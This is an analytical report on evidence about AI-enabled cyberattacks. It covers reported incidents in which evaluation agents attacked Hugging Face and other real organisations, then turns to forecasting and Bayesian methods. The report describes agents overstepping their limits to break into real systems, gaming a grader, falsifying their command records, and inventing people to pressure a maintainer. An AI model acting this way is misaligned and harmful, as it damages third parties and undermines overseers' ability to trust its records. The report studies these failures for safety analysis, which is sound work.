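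A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check the evidence behind a claim, and that evidence is sometimes good. Unit 42 published the steps the hacker's agent took and acknowledged that the agent compromised nothing, even though this admission does little to help sell security software. OpenAI's statement that its safeguards refused the hacker's requests is harder to assess, because it makes OpenAI look good and Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations to compare it with.

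The session logs in Unit 42's report are good evidence of what the agent did, but they don't support Unit 42's estimate of how much human work it saved. Unit 42 writes that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes. A competent person with ordinary scanning tools would probably need a day or two to compare the same ten product families and check the same few dozen systems.

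## Evaluations in which AI agents attacked real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The test stopped being contained when the agents reached another company's servers, but this was not misuse, because no person meant any harm. Within weeks, Anthropic and AISI reported that agents in their own hacking tests had also acted against real organisations.

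Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why the US authorities aren't charging OpenAI with computer crime. He compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. These accidents are valuable evidence because the victims were real and the developers had records of what the agents did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. To measure the most they could do, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and given some agents far more computing power than its customers get. Each agent was instructed to use only its assigned flaw.

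Many agents had probably been given tasks that were impossible for them to solve. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered one another in the process.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with its safeguards on.

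The main events were:

- 8 July: agents set up the message board and reached the internet.
- 10 July: an agent found working Hugging Face login details that somebody had exposed online, and shared them.
- 11 July: agents got into Hugging Face's live systems.
- 13 July: Hugging Face cut them off.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- 20 July: OpenAI, while investigating an alert about its own network, found evidence that its agents had done it.
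- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to part of its network and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets that appeared related to hacking tests.

In its timeline, which Schneier quotes at length, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour on average. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts the actions by day, with 7,677 (44%) on 11 July. The total covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the real number may be higher. It also includes preparations outside Hugging Face's systems, which the agents first entered on the third day.

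Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed that an automatic grader would read their records and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They attacked a company to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

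No person chose Hugging Face as a target or directed the attack. The agents gave one another assignments, and for a while a single agent handed out about a tenth of them. OpenAI's staff had chances to intervene beforehand. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted them to unusual activity in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They shut it down, made some fixes and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet.

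OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own models. By then, The Decoder reports, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### What others could confirm

The break-in itself is not in doubt, because Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it five days before OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The two companies then found that their evidence matched. Login details that OpenAI recovered from its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

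For the first few weeks, Hugging Face, the victim of the hack, was a better source than OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short list of points. OpenAI published its full technical report later, after hiring the security company CrowdStrike to help check its main findings.

Hugging Face could see that agents were doing the hacking, but it couldn't see their instructions. Outsiders depend on OpenAI and on METR's investigators for that information. The investigators read the agents' instructions and reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts and found that practically all the agents had started with an ordinary ExploitGym task, which is the best evidence that no person ordered the attack.

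The investigation was narrow, though. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit did not cover the extent of the break-in, and they could not run the main model themselves. METR took no payment, and it says that OpenAI was forthcoming with data and that any important removals are disclosed in the report.

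The records were too long for anyone to read in full. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to analyze them with GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model's analysis often adopted the point of view of the agents in the records, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. Hugging Face also used AI for its analysis. It switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to process so much attack material.

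Some of the records were also false, because the agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were obvious, small-scale trials, and the agents' stated aim was nearly always to fool the grader rather than people, but METR could not rule out subtler changes. Even so, investigators of a crime very rarely have both the victim's evidence and the attackers' recorded reasoning.

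### The British and Anthropic incidents

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated networks. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%).

Most of the actions were part of one agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

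AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not know when, or to what extent, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

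Anthropic began reviewing its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got internet access. Across six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the tests, had left the connection open.

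The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. It then used login details from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further in.
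- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it realised that the system was real.

The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had noticed nothing. Without the developer's records, these break-ins might have remained unknown.

In August, Anthropic came across runs that its first search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

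Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than model failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. A model's explanation of its actions is therefore weaker evidence than a record of those actions.

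### Why the rates can't be compared

AISI and Anthropic counted different things in different conditions, so their rates of agent misbehavior can't be compared directly. AISI's rate was about 8% (ten runs out of 122), roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of about 0.004% (six out of 141,006).

| | AISI | Anthropic's first review | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 122 | 141,006 | Tens of thousands |
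| Internet access | Given on purpose | Open by mistake in the incidents | Obtained by the agents |
| What counted | Unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, even if they failed | Break-ins to real systems | Taking part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| Number found | 19 actions in 10 runs | 3 incidents in 6 runs | About 700 agents |

The biggest problem is counting the runs in which an agent had a real opportunity. All of AISI's agents had internet access. Anthropic's 141,006 runs are those in which Claude could have obtained access, but it may not have been connected in all of them. If, hypothetically, only 1,000 had an open connection, the rate would be 0.6% rather than 0.004%. Dividing Anthropic's seven known runs by the 481 million transcripts in its later search would make Claude look nearly 3,000 times safer than the 0.004% rate does, with no change in the models'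 behavior.

Much of what AISI counted was also unsuccessful, so it would not appear in a count of break-ins. AISI's experts could examine its small set of runs closely, whereas Anthropic relied on an automated search that is known to have missed some. Another difference, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), is that Anthropic's agents got internet access by accident, while AISI's had it by design. An agent told it is offline has some reason to think everything it finds is part of the exercise.

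The runs were not always independent either. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. At OpenAI, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack soon after it began. The attack by 700 agents was closer to one event that spread than to 700 separate decisions, and a per-agent rate would hide this.

### What the agents did without people

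The upper-bound argument depends on people helping the AI past difficult steps, but nobody did that in the Hugging Face attack. The agents picked the target, broke in, extended their access and decided what to take. Some AI systems can therefore carry out a whole attack on a real company without a person correcting them, so the argument no longer holds in general. It may still hold for a particular crime, where a weaker model may have needed its user's help.

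However, a large group of agents carried out this attack. METR thinks that a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-running one, would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones. Agents did jobs that people do in a criminal gang, such as dividing up the work and recruiting others for risky experiments. The attack is a lower bound on what hundreds of these agents can do together, and is weaker evidence of what one can do alone.

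It is also mostly evidence about a model that criminals could not get. GPT-5.6 Sol played a much smaller part. One of its agents repeated a technique that had already worked and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the server's access limits blocked its attempts to go much further. This is consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol's failure in every run on AISI's Zero Energy network.

OpenAI also provided resources that a criminal would have to find, starting with computing power. At a hypothetical $100 per agent, 1,200 agents would cost $120,000. A government or a successful extortion gang could pay that, but the hacker whom Fagerland watched spent only about $50 on each website he broke into.

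The hacking task and the missing safeguards affect what these evaluations show about agents' willingness to attack real systems more than what they show about their ability to do so. The agents had been told to attack something, and Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. In OpenAI's early experiments, adding the software and standing instructions from its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. If the original rate were 1%, a 100-fold reduction would still leave 100 cases in every million runs.

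Hugging Face was a more realistic target than a practice network because it had real defenders, who noticed the agents and removed them. But the agents got in on a Saturday and had until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach somebody within minutes on any day. Many of the agents' runs had also ended by the morning of 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, so the drop in activity was not entirely due to the defenders. Nobody can tell how far the agents would have got with more time, or against a company that responded faster.

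Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence of ability, because Claude mostly used basic methods and found no complex flaws.

### The sceptics' case

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online attacks, urged readers to keep it in proportion. Its article *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* objects that OpenAI had weakened the safeguards on purpose, that the account was preliminary and came from the company itself, and that a story about a model powerful enough to hack a partner is good advertising. It adds that any security professional would recognise the techniques.

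SANS is largely right about the techniques, and it accepted that the agents' autonomy was new. Attackers commonly use stolen login details, but previously unknown software flaws are less ordinary, and the agents used several. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog, which makes software the agents exploited, confirmed a flaw and credited OpenAI with eight in its release notes, though the agents did not necessarily use all of them in this attack. Regardless of the techniques, the doubt had been about whether AI could put the steps together without help.

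SANS also pointed out that the strongest models solved only about 10–20% of the tasks in tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI's later figures make this less reassuring. If no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, each of the other 700 (78%) had received a correct answer from at least one model. That figure counts any success in many attempts and may include cheating, so it is not a fair score for one model, but it is relevant to an attacker who runs hundreds of agents and needs only one to succeed.

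Much of the independent corroboration that the story lacked in July now exists. At the time, it was reasonable to object that the story was self-reported, and SANS advised treating it as marketing until someone independent corroborated it. Hugging Face had blamed autonomous agents before it knew they were OpenAI's, so it can't have been trying to flatter OpenAI. Hugging Face did have some interest of its own, since it credited AI with helping to catch the intruders and praised an open-weight model of the kind it hosts, but that interest doesn't explain why its evidence matched OpenAI's.

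Commercial motives may still have shaped the developers' accounts, but some details are unflattering. A company that wanted only to advertise its model would be unlikely to reveal that its staff had let a suspicious run continue, or that it had needed a week to recognise its own attack. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins frankly but judged the models that had carried them out too leniently. Its revision of that account suggests that self-interest may affect developers' explanations more than the facts they report.

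OpenAI says its normal safeguards would have stopped the attack, but this claim has had less outside scrutiny. METR thinks the hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this as part of its investigation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more alarmed than SANS had been a month earlier. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last such warning.

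## How to combine the two kinds of evidence

Few attacks are as well documented as the one on Hugging Face, so people usually have to use records of misuse and test results to fill gaps in each other. Records of misuse can show evaluators what to test, and test results can help predict when criminals will gain a capability. Even a lack of known cases is evidence, but its strength depends on how likely it is that someone would have tried and that the public would have found out.

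### Building tests from recorded misuse

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used records of misuse to design a set of hacking tests. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, describe four steps:

1. Choose typical attack chains. The researchers started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence group had recorded. They added other incident reports and experts' advice, and picked kinds of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. They count seven but list six: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, slipping commands into a website's database, and exploiting unknown flaws.
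2. Find the costly steps in each chain. A step can be costly because it takes a lot of time, labour or expertise, or because it is hard to repeat against many victims. Finding an unknown flaw, for example, can take specialists months.
3. Write tests for those steps. With outside organisations, the researchers wrote 50 new challenges. Some ask the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single system, some to do a job without setting off security software, and some to work through a simulated network.
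4. Estimate how much AI reduces the cost of each step, then combine the estimates into one score. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods.

Measuring cost is useful because an AI that usually fails can still save an attacker a lot of money. Suppose an expert would charge $4,000 for a step, while an AI attempt costs $20 and works one time in ten. The attacker would pay about $200 per success, as long as they can tell when an attempt has worked.

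Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of the 50 challenges. It solved both trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. Each attempt was limited to 30 commands, and 16% of the 1,270 attempts succeeded. The researchers concluded that the model could not carry out a whole attack or help much with a serious one.

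That result is now out of date. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could take over AISI's simulated company network from start to finish. Even open-weight models can now do much more than Gemini 2.0 Flash could. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. These tests differ from DeepMind's, so the scores don't show how many of DeepMind's 50 challenges a current model would solve.

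The method has held up better than the score. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from the misuse records and their own results that evaluators focused too much on exploiting flaws and too little on avoiding detection and keeping access. Attackers had already asked Gemini to help them take apart security software and silently install an email plug-in. A year later, the Russian group GTG-20006 was using AI agents to keep its malware hidden.

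But the records could not show what attackers would do with better AI. Many of the records came from state-linked groups using a chatbot, so the requests were mostly for help with single steps, such as writing a script or researching a known flaw. Attackers don't ask a chatbot for something it obviously can't do, such as running an attack on a thousand websites overnight. Rodriguez and colleagues tried to allow for this by including attack patterns they expected in the future and planning to update the collection.

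Their challenges on exploiting flaws also deliberately left the model no way to get in with a stolen password. This makes sense for measuring one skill, but exposed passwords were among attackers' preferred ways in during 2026. Other challenges in the set did involve finding login details inside a network, and an evaluator who wants to predict crime would need to weight those heavily.

### From a test result to a date

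When a leading closed model passes a test for a dangerous capability, its developer can still limit what attackers do with it. Open-weight models usually reach the same capability after a delay, and adding that delay to the date of the test result gives a rough date by which attackers could have the capability without anyone monitoring their use.

AISI measures how long open models take to match closed ones by finding a closed model that scored about the same as a new open one and comparing their release dates. Epoch AI does something similar with an index that combines several cyber tests.

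| Who measured it | Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
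| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's figure looks worse for open models than AISI's shortest one, partly because the two organisations count differently. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3 with the closed models of six to seven months before October, when they were writing. Counting from GLM-5.3's release in August, as AISI would, gives four to five months. Both methods are reasonable, since AISI's measures how long an ability takes to reach an open model, and Epoch's measures how far behind someone limited to open models is on a given day.

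Open models with about the same delay in months can also differ greatly in ability. On Epoch's index, the closed models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview score 157, 162 and 165, and the open model GLM-5.3 scores 160. The three closed models came out within about two months of one another, so an open model could score anywhere from 157 to 165 and still be roughly six to seven months behind in October. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

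The estimated lag between open and closed models also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two on 17 benchmarks of general ability. It puts open models 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models for tests they can see. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, so someone using only that test would find no lag.

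*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that the Chinese open model Kimi K3 was significantly behind the newest leading models. But an attacker can pick the best open model, so the shortest delay between leading and open models is usually the one to worry about.

### Checking the forecast

AISI warned in July that its estimate of the usual lag between closed and open models, four to seven months, did not predict when open models would match the sudden jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. That lag would have put the match between August and November. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could also build complete working attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past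 its safeguards 64–100% of the time.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its own safeguards were better. But Epoch's experiments independently support the claim that GLM-5.3 is dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the attacks on Firefox that GLM-5.3 built from published security fixes. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords. So the forecast was about right for working attacks on software, though GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview and is still five points below it on Epoch's index.

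A forecast about real attacks is harder to check. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved all of RAND's hacking challenges in the later retest with almost no human help. At the time, AISI's most recent measurements put open models 6–10 months behind. A forecast based on that lag would have been that attackers would have an open model of similar ability between August and December 2026. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's separate tasks in June, about two months before the start of that range.

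The nearest documented case came in August, when researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, may describe the same attack. It says suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an unnamed Asian country in mid-August.

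The timing fits the forecast, but the case supports it only weakly. Axios does not name the model, and "open-source agents" may mean only that the software around the model was open. If the agents ran on a closed model, the attack is not evidence about the delay. In a year with so many attacks, one was also likely to fall within a window of several months.

ARTEX is a better guide to what happens after an open model comes out. DeepSeek V4-Pro reached the level of Opus 4.5 on AISI's separate tasks around April 2026, but the ARTEX framework only came out in July, and attackers using it, mostly with DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models, do not appear in the FBI's account until August. A forecast of widespread misuse should therefore allow time for somebody to build convenient software and for attackers to find it. Attackers who want to avoid renting computers may wait longer still. Epoch AI found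 in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the leading models within a year.

The same method gives a forecast that people can check in 2027. GPT-6 Astra, which took over AISI's hardest simulated network in all 11 of its completed runs, was on Epoch's index by October 2026. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one could match this result between February and May 2027. Criminals who get past a closed model's safeguards could use this capability earlier, and the forecast could be wrong if open developers fall further behind or stop releasing their best models.

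### How much silence is worth

Suppose a year passes with no reports of criminals using GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox users in the way Ament and colleagues did. This might mean that the attack doesn't work outside a laboratory, that nobody tried it, or that somebody did and the public never found out.

Simple probability can help here. Let *a* be the chance that attackers would use a capable model for a particular attack, and *d* the chance that their attack would become public. If the model is capable, the chance of a public case is *ad*, so the chance of no public case is 1 − *ad*. Assume for now that an incapable model never produces a case, which makes silence certain if the model is incapable. If the chance that the model is capable was *p* before anyone considered the silence, Bayes' rule gives the chance afterwards:

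P(capable | no public case) = *p*(1 − *ad*) / [*p*(1 − *ad*) + (1 − *p*)]

The table starts from even odds (*p* = 0.5). All the numbers are illustrative.

| Chance that attackers use it (*a*) | Chance that a case becomes public (*d*) | Chance of no public case if the model is capable | Chance that the model is capable, given no public case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 45% |
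| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 22% |

The absence of known misuse is strong evidence that models lack an ability only if attackers would probably use that ability and investigators would probably detect it. It is weak evidence if attackers nearly always hide their use, or if nobody wants to attack, even when investigators would catch every attempt. In biology, almost nobody wants to attack, and investigators might miss an attempt. The lack of known AI-assisted biological attacks is therefore very weak evidence of what the models can or can't do.

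Access also matters. Before attackers can get a model, *a* is close to zero, so a lack of cases is almost no evidence about the model's capability. The forecast date for an open model to catch up is therefore also roughly when a lack of cases starts to count as evidence.

For common crimes, the number of attacks can make up for poor detection. If each attack has a 5% chance of becoming public and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attacks becomes public is about 92%. The chances may not be independent, since one careful gang could hide all 50. But a long period without public cases is much better evidence when hundreds of careless criminals would want to carry out the attack than when only two intelligence services would try.

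The assumption that an incapable model produces no cases is not quite true, because investigators can blame the wrong model or credit AI with a person's work. If there were a 10% chance of such a false report, the 22% in the last row would rise only to 24%. The same chance of error matters more when a case is reported, because a single case would raise the chance that the model is capable from 50% to about 88%, rather than to 100%.

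If a model has carried out the attack in a realistic test, a lack of public cases is little reason to doubt its ability, but it is still evidence about whether attackers have used it. With *a* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.8, and no doubt about the model's ability, a lack of public cases lowers the chance that anyone has used it from 90% to 64%. The next step would be to investigate what might be stopping attackers, such as cost, safeguards or a lack of interest.

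### A network of probabilities

The calculation about silence covers only whether the model is capable, whether attackers use it, and whether the public finds out. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this on a much larger scale with a Bayesian network. Each factor in the network is a node with several possible states and a probability for each state. Arrows show which factors influence which. When new evidence changes one probability, a program recalculates the others.

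Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, want to use such networks to decide when an AI model has become too risky. AI companies already publish thresholds for this, but most depend on vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift", and a model can only be above or below them. A network would instead give the probability that the risk has reached a chosen level. Test results would help set the probabilities for what a model can do, and threat intelligence would help set those for what attackers are doing.

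In their phishing example, one node with four possible states covers how much AI has increased the number of phishing attacks. The probabilities of those states could depend on nodes for how easily attackers can get suitable AI tools and how well existing defences detect phishing. Other nodes would cover how convincing the messages are and how well attackers choose their victims.

The evidence for some of these nodes is fairly good. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of people clicked on links in automated, personalised messages. That was about the same rate as for messages written by human experts, and far higher than the 12% for traditional messages.

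The arrows are harder to fill in. An industry group counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier. But that period began more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have caused the whole rise, and the count doesn't show how much of it AI caused. Somebody would have to guess how strongly more convincing messages lead to more attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda pointed out that the effect could be very small if writing the messages was never what held criminals back.

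Jackson and colleagues propose asking experts for estimates when data are missing, and counting each answer as a certain number of real observations. Suppose an expert guesses that an attack would succeed 30% of the time, and then 24 of 40 observed attacks succeed. If the expert's guess counts as ten observations, the combined estimate is 54%. If it counts as 100, the combined estimate is 39%. The same evidence can therefore give very different results depending on how confident the expert was, and experts on AI attacks have had few chances to check whether their confidence is justified.

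This is the proposal's main weakness. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI cyber risks are often unavailable, that experts disagree about how serious the threats are, and that security companies may exaggerate a threat to sell products. The network could therefore produce a precise-looking probability based on little more than guesses. Analysts could also count the same evidence twice, for instance if several reports about one campaign all rely on a single company's logs.

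Even when the probabilities in a network are guesses, the network can show which ones affect the result most. In the table on silence, raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.8 barely changes the result when *a* is 0.3, but cuts it from 45% to 22% when *a* is 0.9. Learning how often attacks become public is therefore much more useful for abilities that attackers want. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis, and it is probably the best use of such networks until more data exist.

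They also suggest checking whether a network would have predicted known campaigns, such as GTG-1002, from the information available beforehand. This check is sensible but slow. If one network had given the campaign a 30% chance and another 60%, its occurrence would favour the second by only two to one. Learning which network to trust would require many such campaigns and some record of cases where no campaign occurred.
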